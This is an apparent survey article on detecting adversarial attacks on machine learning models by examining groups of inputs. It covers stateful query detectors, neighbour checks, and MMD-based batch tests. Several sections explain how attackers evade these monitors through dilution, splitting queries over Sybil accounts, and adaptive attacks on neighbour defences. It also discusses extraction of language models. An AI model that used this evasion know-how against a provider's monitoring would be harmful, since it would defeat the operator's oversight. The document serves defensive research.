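# Cohort-based detection of adversarial attacks on machine learning models

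## What a group of inputs shows that a single input hides

Cohort-based detection finds attacks on machine learning models by examining inputs in groups. Many attacks take hundreds or thousands of inputs. Each input could have come from an ordinary user, but together they may form a pattern that ordinary users almost never produce. The group, or cohort, can be a batch of images, everything one customer sent in a week, or the traffic of several customers who seem to be working together.

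In the usual setting, a company runs a model on its own servers, and customers with accounts send it inputs over the internet. Each input is called a query, and the model returns an output for it, such as a label for a photo, a verdict on an email or a page of text. Customers never see the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, so an attacker posing as a customer can learn about the model only from its outputs. The provider sees every query and can keep a record of them. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) point out in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that a defender has no such record when the attacker has a copy of the model and works offline.

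Much of the research concerns image classifiers and their best-known weakness, the adversarial example. If very slight changes to the pixels in a photo of a dog make the model label it "cat", but a person still sees the same dog, the changed photo is an adversarial example. Formally, the distance between the two images is below a small bound, but the model gives them different labels.

An obvious defence is to inspect each input as it arrives. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) reviews many detectors that do this. Some use a second classifier trained to tell clean images from altered ones, while others modify the input slightly and check whether the model's prediction changes. These detectors have a poor record. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes how Carlini and Wagner bypassed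 ten of them, and cites a later result that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as building a model that withstands them. An attacker who can craft an image to fool a network can usually craft one that fools both the network and its detector. Researchers have therefore become interested in how the attacker arrived at the image, which a single image does not show.

### The trails that attacks leave

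In a query-based attack, the attacker sends altered versions of one image to the model and uses the outputs to find a change that makes the model misclassify it. This search is easier when the service returns confidence scores rather than only a label. Chen and colleagues give two reasons why the queries are near-copies of one another. Each step moves only slightly from the current candidate, and to choose the direction of the next step, the attacker needs the model's labels at many random points close to that candidate.

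Label-only attacks can send up to tens of thousands of highly similar queries, according to Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. Newer attacks need far fewer. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) reports that successors to the first label-only attack cut the number by one to three orders of magnitude, and NIST says recent techniques typically use under 1,000. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports an attack on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that averages 3.29 queries per image, barely enough to form a cohort. An older method called RayS needs 244.

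Model extraction leaves different evidence, because the attacker wants to copy the model's behaviour and has no particular interest in any one input. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a process that runs in rounds. The attacker sends a few natural samples, trains a substitute model on the answers, uses the substitute to generate synthetic samples that cover more of the input space, sends those too, and trains again. With language models, this is usually called distillation. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways of doing it through a service that returns only text, mostly with 1,000 queries each. Some of the attacks draw prompts from a fixed pool, while others expand a few seed questions with templates and follow-ups. The queries need not resemble one another closely, but their distribution may reveal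 the attack, through how they are spaced or which topics they keep returning to. For this reason, Juuti and colleagues state that their detector does not try to decide whether an individual query is malicious.

A transfer attack leaves no series of queries to monitor, because the attacker prepares an adversarial example on another model and sends it to the target once. This works because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes and so share some of their mistakes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring queries cannot, by definition, detect such an attack. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% for a transfer attack with altered images against five commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

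These attacks overlap a little. An attacker may train the substitute model on the target model's outputs before using it to craft the adversarial image. The queries that collect those outputs leave a trail, but it is evidence of extraction and ends before the harmful image exists.

### Two meanings of "cohort"

The word covers two arrangements that answer different questions.

One form of cohort-based detection compares a single suspicious input with a cohort of reference inputs that resemble it, such as other pictures of the same kind of object. The detector checks whether the model responds to the suspicious input the way it responds to the reference inputs. Because this method needs only one suspicious input, it can in principle work against a transfer attack.

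A cohort can also consist of incoming inputs, all of them under suspicion. The detector then checks whether the set as a whole looks like ordinary traffic. Liu and colleagues test query detectors this way. They calibrate each detector on batches of innocent queries, then apply it to fresh innocent batches and to attack batches of the same size. A stateful detector, which stores past queries and compares each new one with them, also belongs in this category even though it judges one query at a time, because the stored queries are no more trustworthy than the new one.

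### The parts of a detector

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) divide stateful detectors into components. With small changes, the same division fits most other cohort detectors.

The detector first reduces each input to a short description, called its features, because raw pixels and raw text are hard to compare usefully. Shifting an image by a few pixels, for example, changes almost every number in it. A common choice is a similarity encoder, a neural network that maps inputs that look alike to nearby points. The detector also needs a stored history. For a stateful detector, this is a query store, which the provider keeps either for each account separately or for all accounts together. For a test on batches, it is a sample of normal data. The detector uses the features and the history to compute a statistic, one number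 that should be different for attacks. Chen and colleagues built the first stateful detector aimed at catching attackers as they create adversarial examples, and its statistic is the average distance from a new query to its nearest stored neighbours.

The detector raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold. When a stateful detector finds a new query too similar to stored ones, the match is called a collision. The system then refuses the query, bans the account, or passes the case to a human reviewer.

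The detection threshold affects both the false positive rate and power. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs, batches or accounts that the detector flags. Power is the probability that it flags a real attack. A stricter threshold lowers both, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

Three papers count false alarms differently, so their rates are not comparable. Chen and colleagues set their threshold to flag 0.1% of innocent queries, which would produce a thousand false alarms a day on a service with a million daily queries. Juuti and colleagues count a false positive whenever at least one alarm goes off in a run of 50 innocent queries. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, aims for an alarm in at most 1% of the weeks that contain no attack.

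### How large a cohort has to be

Suppose a detector's scores are scaled so that innocent inputs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and attack inputs average 0.2. The score is nearly useless for judging a single input, because a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of innocent inputs and only about 1.7% of attack inputs.

The average of *n* independent scores, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation (its standard error) of 1/√*n*, which is 0.05 for 400 inputs. If all 400 belong to the attack, their average centres on 0.2, four standard errors above the mean for innocent inputs. Only 1% of innocent cohorts exceed a threshold of 2.33 standard errors, but the attack cohort exceeds it about 95% of the time. Testing the average instead of each input separately therefore raises power from 1.7% to about 95% at the same false positive rate.

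If only a tenth of the cohort belongs to the attack and the rest averages 0, the shift in the average falls to 0.02. For that shift to equal four standard errors, the standard error must be 0.005, which requires 40,000 inputs.

In general, write *s* for the attack's share of the cohort, *d* for the shift of each attack input and *n* for the size of the cohort. The average then lies

z = *s* · *d* · √*n*

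standard errors from normal. Solving for the size gives *n* = z² / (*s*²*d*²). The cohort needed grows with the inverse square of the attack's share: halve the share and the detector needs four times as many inputs.

| Attack's share of the cohort | Shift of the average | Inputs needed for 4 standard errors | Attack inputs among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 | 400 | 400 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 1,600 | 800 |
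| 10% | 0.02 | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| 1% | 0.002 | 4,000,000 | 40,000 |

The last column shows the attacker's gain. When attack inputs make up 1% of the total, 40,000 of them get through before the evidence is as strong as it was after 400 undisguised ones. The attacker needs nearly four million innocent inputs to hide them in.

The same formula implies a square-root law for the attacker. In traffic of *n* inputs, the number of attack inputs that can stay below a given z grows only with √*n*. *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) derives this law for secret radio transmission. A listener adds up the power received over *n* time slots. Background noise makes that total vary by an amount proportional to √*n*, and a sender who wants to stay hidden must keep the added power within that variation. The hidden message therefore becomes smaller relative to the transmission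 as the transmission gets longer.

Khilar applies the law to query monitoring. In its chat logs, 1.48% of ordinary queries fell into the region useful to someone copying the model. An attacker who sends 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks can therefore send about 290 useful ones by matching the ordinary rate. The law allows only about 51 more. This calculation considerably favours the defender because it assumes that the monitor already knows which accounts to watch.

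An average is not always the best statistic. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, study the same kind of cohort, in which nearly all scores come from the normal distribution around 0 and a small share come from one centred higher. When that share is below about 1/√*n*, the shifted scores are too few to show in any sum, but they may still show among the extreme values. Higher criticism, an idea of the statistician John Tukey, compares the number of scores beyond a cut-off with the number expected by chance. For example, 250 tests at the 5% level would produce an average of 12.5 significant results by chance alone, so 11 significant results are not evidence of a real effect. Donoho and Jin repeat the comparison over a range of cut-offs and keep the largest excess.

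*Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) simulates a million scores and shifts a thousand of them by two standard deviations. The average of such a cohort lies only two standard errors from normal, so a test on the average with a 1% false positive rate detects about 37% of shifted cohorts. Higher criticism separates shifted cohorts from normal ones well because it picks up the excess of extreme scores in the tail. Chance puts about 32 of a million unshifted scores above 4, and the shifted thousand add about 23 more, roughly four times the usual variation in that count. But this advantage depends on attack inputs that are already fairly unusual individually. With a shift of 0.2, the tail contains almost no extra scores, and the plain average is close to the best possible test.

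### When innocent inputs are not independent

All of these calculations depend heavily on the assumption that inputs are independent, so that one innocent score carries no information about the next. Suppose every pair of innocent scores has a correlation of just 0.01. The standard error for 400 inputs then rises from 0.05 to 0.11, and no cohort, however large, brings it below 0.1. As a result, a cohort made up entirely of attack inputs never stands out by more than two standard errors, and one in which a tenth of the inputs are attacks never stands out by more than 0.2 standard errors.

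Real traffic is correlated in this way even without an attacker. Lee and colleagues mention surveillance video, whose frames are nearly identical. Juuti and colleagues give the example of a car that photographs the same road sign repeatedly as it approaches. Khilar notes that a homework deadline sends hundreds of students to language models with the same problems, and concludes that a monitor can catch a campaign only when the campaign's accounts, taken together, look stranger than every cluster of innocent users active that week.

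Dependence also distorts estimates of a detector's performance. One of Khilar's tests produced no false alarms in 960 windows of traffic. If the windows were independent, that result would put the false positive rate below about 0.3%. But they came from only 24 weeks, and windows from the same week share the same trends, so the upper bound is about 12%. Khilar also sets thresholds by comparison with whole past weeks, because shuffling individual accounts or queries into artificial "normal" weeks would erase the coordination among innocent users that the detector has to tolerate.

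The method also assumes that the defender knows the normal average score exactly. If ordinary users change their habits enough to move that average by 0.02, the shift looks the same as an attack that makes up a tenth of the traffic.

### What an attacker can change

The evidence of an attack, *s* · *d* · √*n*, has three factors. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows that a detector is in place and can try to lower any of them.

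An attacker can lower the share *s* by dilution, mixing attack inputs with innocent ones until the cohort as a whole looks normal. This takes extra queries that serve no other purpose. Juuti and colleagues estimate that, to evade their own detector, an extraction attack would need to add at least three to ten dummy queries for each original query. If the total number of queries is fixed, dilution leaves fewer for the attack itself. When Khilar replaced half of a copying campaign's queries with natural prompts, the small model trained on the answers lost between a quarter and a half of what it would otherwise have gained on a test of school mathematics.

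The attacker can also reduce *n* by splitting the attack among cohorts. If the attacker spreads the 400 inputs over 16 accounts, each account holds 25 and its average is one standard error from normal. At a 1% false positive rate, one or two of the 16 would probably trigger the alarm, but in a service with 100,000 accounts, so would about a thousand innocent ones. The cost of splitting depends on the price of an account. Chen and colleagues assume that each account requires something like a valid credit card or phone number. Feng and colleagues consider Sybil accounts, many accounts controlled by one actor, so cheap that keeping a history for each account offers little protection. The 24,000 or so fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in one set of copying campaigns in 2026 suggest that accounts can be that easy to get. The provider can respond by pooling accounts, but unless it can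 tell which ones belong together, the pool will also include all the innocent users, whose inputs dilute the attack.

The attacker's remaining option is to reduce *d*, the amount each input moves the score, by making the inputs less alike or more like ordinary traffic. In a query-based attack, this interferes with the search, which needs answers from points close together. Feng and colleagues describe the trade-off for attackers who rotate each image, shift it or add noise before sending it. Stronger changes hide the queries better but make the answers less useful. How steep the trade-off is depends on the detector's features. Many detectors measure similarity with a fast approximation because the exact comparison would take too long. Lee and colleagues show for one such detector that an attacker can craft queries that look far apart under the approximation but are still close enough for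 the attack to work.

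## Checking one image against a cohort of similar images

A cohort can help detect an attack even when the attacker sends only one image. Goswami, Ratha and Pankanti (2021) describe a method in *Cohort based adversarial attack detection*, a patent that IBM applied for in August 2019 and received in June 2021. A classifier first labels the incoming image. The system then searches a repository for similar-looking images, which form the cohort. A second model classifies the cohort, and the system compares the result with the first model's label. If the comparison suggests that the image is adversarial, the system takes a countermeasure, such as refusing the image. IBM received a second patent with the same title and inventors in June 2023, according to Patent Leaderboard's page *Gaurav Goswami*.

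Because an adversarial image looks almost identical to the original, a search for similar-looking images should return pictures of what it really shows. The attacker has not altered those pictures, so the second model should label most of them correctly.

### How much disagreement to require

Suppose the first model labels an uploaded photo "truck". The system retrieves the ten most similar images, and the second model labels eight of them "dog", one "cat" and one "truck". Nine of the ten labels differ from the first model's, which would be odd if the photo showed a truck.

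Most cases are less clear, and the patent's abstract sets no threshold. To see what is at stake, assume that each neighbour disagrees with the first label with a probability of 10% for an ordinary photo and 80% for an adversarial one. For an innocent but unusual photo, such as a dog in the cab of a truck, assume 50%. These rates are invented. If the neighbours are independent, they give the following results:

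| Disagreeing neighbours needed for an alarm | Ordinary photos flagged | Unusual innocent photos flagged | Adversarial photos missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7% | 95% | under 0.1% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.2% | 62% | 0.6% |
| 7 of 10 | under 0.01% | 17% | 12% |
| 9 of 10 | under 0.01% | 1% | 62% |

Suppose a service receives a million innocent photos a day and 1% of them are unusual. At a threshold of seven, the 10,000 unusual photos cause about 1,700 false alarms, and the 990,000 ordinary ones cause about nine. The false positive rate therefore depends almost entirely on how many of the innocent photos are unusual.

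Real neighbours are correlated because a single search picks all ten. If that search lands among the wrong images, most of the ten will be wrong.

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, use data to put disagreement on a meaningful scale. Their repository is the set of images that trained the network, and they compare images by the network's internal features. A neural network works in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers. At every layer, the method finds the 75 training images whose outputs are closest to those of the new image *x*. For each possible label *j*, it then counts the neighbours that disagree:

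α(*x*, *j*) = number of neighbours of *x*, over all layers, whose label is not *j*

With four layers there are 300 neighbours, so the count runs from 0 to 300. The method also computes this count for a calibration set, several hundred innocent images kept out of training, using their correct labels. Each possible label for the new image then gets a score:

p(*x*, *j*) = share of calibration images whose count is at least α(*x*, *j*)

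Suppose 40 of an image's 300 neighbours don't match the label "3". If 150 of 750 calibration images have 40 or more mismatches, the label "3" scores 20%. The method predicts the highest-scoring label and reports its score as the prediction's credibility.

Rejecting every image with a credibility below 5% rejects at most about 5% of innocent images from the same source as the calibration set. For such an image, the count for the correct label is equally likely to fall anywhere in the calibration ranking, so the correct label scores below 5% about 5% of the time. Credibility is the highest score of any label, so it can't be lower than the correct label's score and falls below 5% no more often.

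The guarantee does not cover images from a different distribution. Papernot and McDaniel tested a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Its average credibility was 6% on letters of the alphabet and 9% on digits rotated by 45 degrees. These low scores are appropriate, since the network has learned nothing relevant to these images. But a security team that treated low credibility as a sign of attack would spend much of its time investigating harmless images, such as crooked scans.

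### Attackers who do not know about the check

Papernot and McDaniel tested three standard attacks that use the network's parameters but not the neighbours. The table gives the share of adversarial images classified correctly, first by the network alone and then with the neighbour method.

| Attack | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign (one large step) | 27.1% → 54.9% | 9.3% → 28.6% | 12.3% → 22.3% |
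| Basic iterative (many small steps) | 0.7% → 16.8% | 4.7% → 17.9% | 6.5% → 13.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner (smallest change that works) | 0.7% → 94.4% | 4.7% → 80.5% | 3.0% → 74.5% |

Accuracy on clean images barely changed, and most of the remaining errors had low credibility. The method does best against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which changes an image just enough to cross the network's final decision boundary, so many of the image's neighbours still belong to the correct class. It does worst against the basic iterative attack. Papernot and McDaniel suspect that this attack gives images some real characteristics of the wrong class, which would also explain why its images often fool other models. If so, a neighbour check may be most likely to miss the adversarial images that most often fool other models.

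Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) tested a transfer attack in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*. Their system finds an image's 50 nearest neighbours in a database of up to 50 billion images and averages the model's predictions for them, giving more weight to confident predictions. It uses this average to label the image, in place of the model's prediction for the image itself, without flagging the image as a possible attack.

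The transfer test used adversarial images prepared on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, to attack the larger ResNet-50. Both models sort images into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. Without a defence, ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.1% of clean images and 4.6% of adversarial ones. Using each image's neighbours from a database raised accuracy on adversarial images to 58.7% when the database held a billion social media images with hashtags matching ImageNet categories. With only the 1.3 million ImageNet training images, accuracy was 31.2%. A database of 50 billion randomly chosen images, stored with more compressed features, gave 49.1%, less than the smaller hashtag database. For databases built the same way, each doubling in size added a roughly fixed number of percentage points.

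These results show roughly how well the comparison in IBM's patent might work at this scale. On the adversarial images, the model was right 4.6% of the time and the neighbours 58.7%, so their labels must have differed on at least 54% of the images. On clean images, the model was right 76.1% of the time and the neighbours 68.1%, so the labels differed on at least 8%. Flagging every image whose two labels differed would therefore have caught more than half of the transfer attacks, but with a false positive rate of at least 8%.

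A detector would probably work better if it compared broader categories. Dubey and colleagues found that the neighbours' errors were often between similar classes, such as golden retriever and labrador. An attacker who wants an objectionable image to pass as harmless gains nothing from such a small error, so a detector could ignore these differences with little loss.

### Attackers who know about the check

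An adaptive attacker must change the model's prediction and also move the image's features close to those of images from the wrong class, to keep the number of disagreeing neighbours low. Papernot and McDaniel expected this to require changes that a person would notice. They tested an attacker who knows the training set and makes the first layer's output resemble its output for an image of another class. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of handwritten digits when each pixel could change by up to 30% of its range, and on 70.0% of house numbers when the limit was 10%. They argue that the successful images had become ambiguous or looked like the wrong digit to a human.

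Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, showed that an attack can be stronger if it doesn't try to imitate one particular image, since the attacker only needs enough neighbours from the wrong class. A tiny change to the pixels usually leaves the number of such neighbours the same, so the attacker can't tell from the count which direction to try. They therefore replaced the count with a smooth approximation that responds to tiny changes. With each pixel allowed to change by up to 20% of its range, their attack cut the accuracy of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors on MNIST from 98.8% to 17.4%. The earlier type of attack, under the same limit, left it at 88.9%. A few of the altered digits might mislead people too, such as a 4 whose open top had closed to resemble a 9, but most would not.

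An attacker must distort an image more to make it look credible than to fool the classifier. When Sitawarin and Wagner aimed for small changes, every attack succeeded with an average distortion of 2.16 (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), but the average credibility was only 4.8%. At a distortion of 3.38, average credibility rose to 37.6%, compared with 66% for clean digits, and the method still classified fewer than 1% of the attacked images correctly. A threshold high enough to reject a typical image from the second attack could also reject up to about 38% of clean images.

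Dubey and colleagues designed attacks on their own defence and found that it offered only limited robustness when the attacker had the same model, features and database. The defence's accuracy fell as the attacker's database grew and as it shared more images with the defender's. When the overlap was small, the defence remained effective even though the attacker knew how it worked. They argue that a small overlap is realistic because an outsider would struggle to assemble the same hundreds of millions of images. That seems plausible for a company with a large private collection, but much less plausible for a check built on a public dataset.

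Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, assumed that the attacker can see the neighbours. They ran an improved version of their attack against Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, a single-layer version of it, and a small MNIST copy of the web-scale defence. None was more robust than a network with adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples with their correct labels. All of them could look robust under a weaker attack, partly because thorough attacks on neighbour methods used to be very slow. Against a plain classifier with five neighbours, an earlier attack took 44 hours, while theirs took five minutes and found smaller changes. The MNIST test suggests that the neighbours add little protection once the attacker can see them, though it cannot settle how well a database of a billion images would resist attack.

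*Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph* (Abusnaina, 2021) reports that its neighbour-based detector outperformed earlier detectors on ImageNet and two smaller datasets, including in tests that give the attacker full access. But earlier detectors are a weak standard. In August 2025, *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025) still described most detectors as either collapsing when the attacker has full access or failing to generalise across types of attack.

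### Why the check cannot link inputs

This method's result depends only on the image and the repository, so it can catch a transfer attack without a history of queries. However, it can't recognise an attack campaign, because it doesn't record who sent an image or what else they sent.

A query-based attack that starts from a dog photo submits many near-copies of it. The method passes each copy that the model still labels "dog", because the label matches those of the copy's neighbours. It may flag copies labelled "truck", but it doesn't link these flags to one another.

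An attacker can also get past the check by trying repeatedly. With the threshold of seven in the example above, the check misses 12% of adversarial photos, so an attacker who sends ten different ones has about a 72% chance of getting at least one through, if the outcomes are independent. Chen and colleagues designed their stateful detector without the assumption, common in earlier defences, that a defence must judge each input alone.

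## Testing whether a whole batch differs from normal data

The neighbour check tests one image at a time. A provider can instead compare a whole batch of incoming inputs with a reference set of inputs it trusts, using a two-sample test. The test estimates how unlikely the observed difference between two sets of data would be if both came from the same distribution. It needs no examples of attacks, so in principle it can detect kinds of attack that the provider has never seen. Most research on testing batches for adversarial examples has relied on one statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Arthur Gretton and colleagues developed for data with many dimensions.

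### How the statistic works

If two sets come from the same distribution, an input from one set resembles the members of the other set about as much as it resembles the rest of its own. MMD measures departures from this pattern. It needs a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / *b*²)

Here ‖*x* − *y*‖ is the distance between the two inputs. Identical inputs score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The bandwidth *b* sets how quickly it falls. The test misses real differences if *b* is so small that no two inputs count as similar, or so large that all of them do.

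Write *x* and *x*′ for two different reference inputs, and *y* and *y*′ for two different inputs from the batch. Then

MMD² = average k(*x*, *x*′) + average k(*y*, *y*′) − 2 · average k(*x*, *y*)

Suppose each input is a single number. The reference set is 1, 2, 3, the batch is 6, 7, 8, and *b* is 2. The average similarity is 0.64 within each set and 0.02 between them, so MMD² is about 1.25. Dividing the same six numbers into 1, 3, 7 and 2, 6, 8 gives about −0.46. The estimate can be negative because it leaves out each input's similarity to itself. A value near or below zero gives no sign that the sets differ.

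The name "maximum mean discrepancy" (MMD) comes from an equivalent definition. Any function that assigns a number to each input has a mean over each of the two distributions, and MMD is the largest difference between those means across a family of functions determined by the kernel. For a Gaussian kernel, the family is rich enough that the true MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. But a provider can only estimate the MMD from a finite batch, and noise in that estimate can hide a real difference.

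### The permutation test

To decide whether an MMD is suspiciously large, the provider has to know how much it varies between sets of normal inputs. A permutation test estimates this by pooling the batch with the reference inputs, repeatedly dividing the pool at random into two sets of the original sizes, and recomputing the MMD each time. If the batch is normal, its members come from the same distribution as the reference inputs, so each of these divisions was as likely as the original one.

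Six numbers can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. If the observed split is 1, 2, 3 against 6, 7, 8, only that split and its mirror image give an MMD that large. The p-value is the share of splits at least as extreme as the observed one, so here it is 2/20, or 0.10. An alarm usually requires a p-value of 0.05 or less, so a test with three inputs on each side can never raise one, no matter how far apart the groups are. With four clearly separated scores on each side, there are 70 splits, and the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. A larger reference set also solves the problem. Three inputs and 17 reference inputs can be split in 1,140 ways, so the p-value can be as low as 1/1,140.

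For realistic batches the number of splits is astronomical, so the test draws *R* of them at random:

p = (1 + number of random splits with an MMD at least as large as the observed one) / (*R* + 1)

For a batch of normal data, the observed MMD is equally likely to have any rank among the *R* + 1 values, so the false positive rate is at most 5%. This holds for any statistic and any batch size as long as the inputs are independent, and a better statistic improves only the test's power.

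A 5% false-alarm rate is high for continuous monitoring. A provider that tests 1,000 innocent batches a day would get about 50 false alarms. Reducing the rate to 0.1% lowers the test's power and requires at least 999 random splits, because the p-value from *R* splits cannot fall below 1/(*R* + 1).

### Early results on raw inputs

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) applied MMD to three datasets: the MNIST digits, the DREBIN collection of benign and malicious Android apps, and MicroRNA measurements from the blood serum of people with and without breast cancer. They used the fast gradient sign attack and a saliency-map attack, which changes only the few features that matter most. They also attacked simpler classifiers, namely support vector machines, which separate classes with a flat boundary, and decision trees, which apply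 a series of rules. The table shows the smallest batch of adversarial examples that the test flagged in all 200 repetitions.

| Data | Fast gradient sign | Saliency map | Support vector machine | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 50 | 100 | 10 | not detected at 500 |
| Android apps | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Blood serum | 50 | 10 | not tested | 50 |

The test flagged about 5% of normal batches, as intended. Testing each class separately cut the batch size needed to detect the fast gradient sign attack on app and serum data from 50 inputs to 10, but a provider would have to wait for ten inputs of the same class.

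The test failed on decision trees because the attack changed only one pixel per digit on average. In sets of 1,000 images, the MMD between attacked digits and training digits was 0.100, compared with 0.105 for unmodified test digits and 0.603 for the fast gradient sign attack. Harmless changes can also produce a high MMD. Mirroring the digits gave 0.306, more than twice the 0.140 for the saliency-map attack.

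Grosse and colleagues argue that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, because the classifier would otherwise label them correctly. A successful attack batch contains only inputs that the model misclassifies, whereas their network misclassified fewer than 1% of ordinary digits. But a detector can use this large difference in error rate only if it knows the correct labels. A kernel that compares pixels does not measure errors, and inputs that fool the model need not have unusual pixels.

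In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) repeated the MMD test with their own minimal-change attack. The test did not detect a set of 100 attacked images. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photos in ten classes, it failed even with all 10,000 test images. The attack used no knowledge of the test.

The small size of the changes probably explains much of this. Against an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the attack's average distortion was 0.169. Spread evenly over the image, it would change each colour value by less than one of the 255 brightness steps. Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect adversarial examples.

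### Comparing features instead of pixels

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) proposed such a modification, called semantic-aware MMD (SAMMD), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*. They reproduced the failure on CIFAR-10 and attributed it to how researchers had used MMD: the kernel compared images poorly, researchers had not tuned it for test power, and the shuffling assumed independent inputs.

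Its kernel uses the features that the attacked classifier computes in its second-to-last layer, just before it picks a label. An adversarial image may barely differ from the original in its pixels, but its features at this point must change, or the label would stay the same. The kernel is

k(*x*, *y*) = [(1 − ε) · s(*x*, *y*) + ε] · q(*x*, *y*)

where s is a Gaussian kernel on the features and q is a Gaussian kernel on the images themselves. The small number ε ensures that the true MMD is still zero only for identical distributions. Although this is a "deep" kernel, the classifier inside it stays fixed. Training adjusts only ε and the two bandwidths.

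Gao and colleagues choose these three numbers to maximise power directly. For large batches, power depends mainly on

√*n* · MMD² / σ

where *n* is the batch size and σ measures how noisy the MMD estimate is. The training procedure therefore looks for the kernel with the highest ratio of MMD² to σ. This uses up some of the suspicious data. In the experiments, the method trained on 500 natural and 500 adversarial images, then tested other batches, usually of 500. A provider copying this set-up would need about 1,000 suspicious images.

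The third change accounts for dependence between inputs, which arises when an attacker makes several adversarial images from one photo. When Gao and colleagues generated four per photo, a standard measure of dependence was 2% higher than for natural images at a pixel limit of 8/255, and 14% higher at 20/255. Shuffling breaks up these relationships, so the shuffled sets vary too little and the ordinary test finds differences where none exist. The wild bootstrap keeps the inputs in order and multiplies each input's contribution by a random weight. It gives neighbouring inputs correlated weights to preserve the dependence.

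Dependence among attack inputs doesn't hurt the defender, because it only makes an alarm more likely. The correction for dependence matters for innocent batches, such as consecutive frames from a camera. The experiments provide little evidence about such batches. SAMMD's false positive rates were close to the 5% target, at 5.3% on house numbers and 4.9% on a reduced version of ImageNet, but those images were drawn at random. Gao and colleagues also tuned the weights on natural images, and at the value they chose, the correlation between neighbouring weights is below 1%.

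SAMMD had more statistical power than the older tests against all six attacks, including a version of Carlini and Wagner's, so the kernel was to blame for the 2017 failure. SAMMD was still weak on small batches. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) later reported that on CIFAR-10, SAMMD flagged 83% of batches of 50 adversarial images but only 29% of batches of ten.

### Measuring spread and instability

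Zhou and colleagues designed USAD (uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection) to work with small batches. They argue that MMD responds mainly to where a set of features is centred, while adversarial examples also differ in how widely their features spread and how unstable they are. USAD measures these two properties separately.

The statistic for spread is the variance discrepancy. With a Gaussian kernel on the classifier's features, the spread of a set is

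V = 1 − average similarity of two different members

and the variance discrepancy is the squared difference between the spreads of the two sets. Both MMD and this statistic use the similarities within each set, but they can give opposite results. In the toy example, 1, 2, 3 and 6, 7, 8 have the same spread, so the variance discrepancy is zero although the MMD is large. Compare 1, 2, 3 with 0, 2, 4 instead. MMD² is −0.23, no sign of a difference, but the average similarity within the sets is 0.64 and 0.25, so their spreads clearly differ.

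To measure instability, USAD adds faint random noise to each image 200 times and records how the features respond. It summarizes the responses in a covariance matrix for each image, which shows how much the features vary and which ones vary together. An adversarial image tends to lie close to a boundary between classes, where a little noise can move its features a lot. USAD then compares the matrices of the two sets using the MMD formula with a kernel for matrices. Measuring instability takes the most computation, since a batch of 50 images requires 10,000 passes through the network.

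USAD combines the two statistics into one score, weighting them by how they vary together when both sets are clean to avoid counting the same evidence twice. A permutation test with 100 random splits sets the threshold to give a 5% false positive rate.

Zhou and colleagues compared USAD mainly with SAMMD, MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE and MMD-DUAL. The last three combine several kernels to gain statistical power, but were limited to two kernels each to match the two statistics in USAD. The following results are for CIFAR-10 images attacked with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps from a random starting point and here could change each pixel value by at most 4/255. Every batch consists entirely of adversarial images.

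| Test | 10 images | 20 images | 30 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29% | 49% | 65% | 83% |
| MMDAgg | 34% | 48% | 63% | 91% |
| MMD-FUSE | 52% | 89% | 99% | 100% |
| MMD-DUAL | 75% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Instability alone | 49% | 83% | 96% | 100% |
| Spread alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Spread alone accounts for all of the detection in this case, but the instability measure helps on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50 classifier and the fast gradient sign attack at the same limit, spread alone flagged 52% of batches of 50, instability alone flagged 93%, and USAD flagged 97%.

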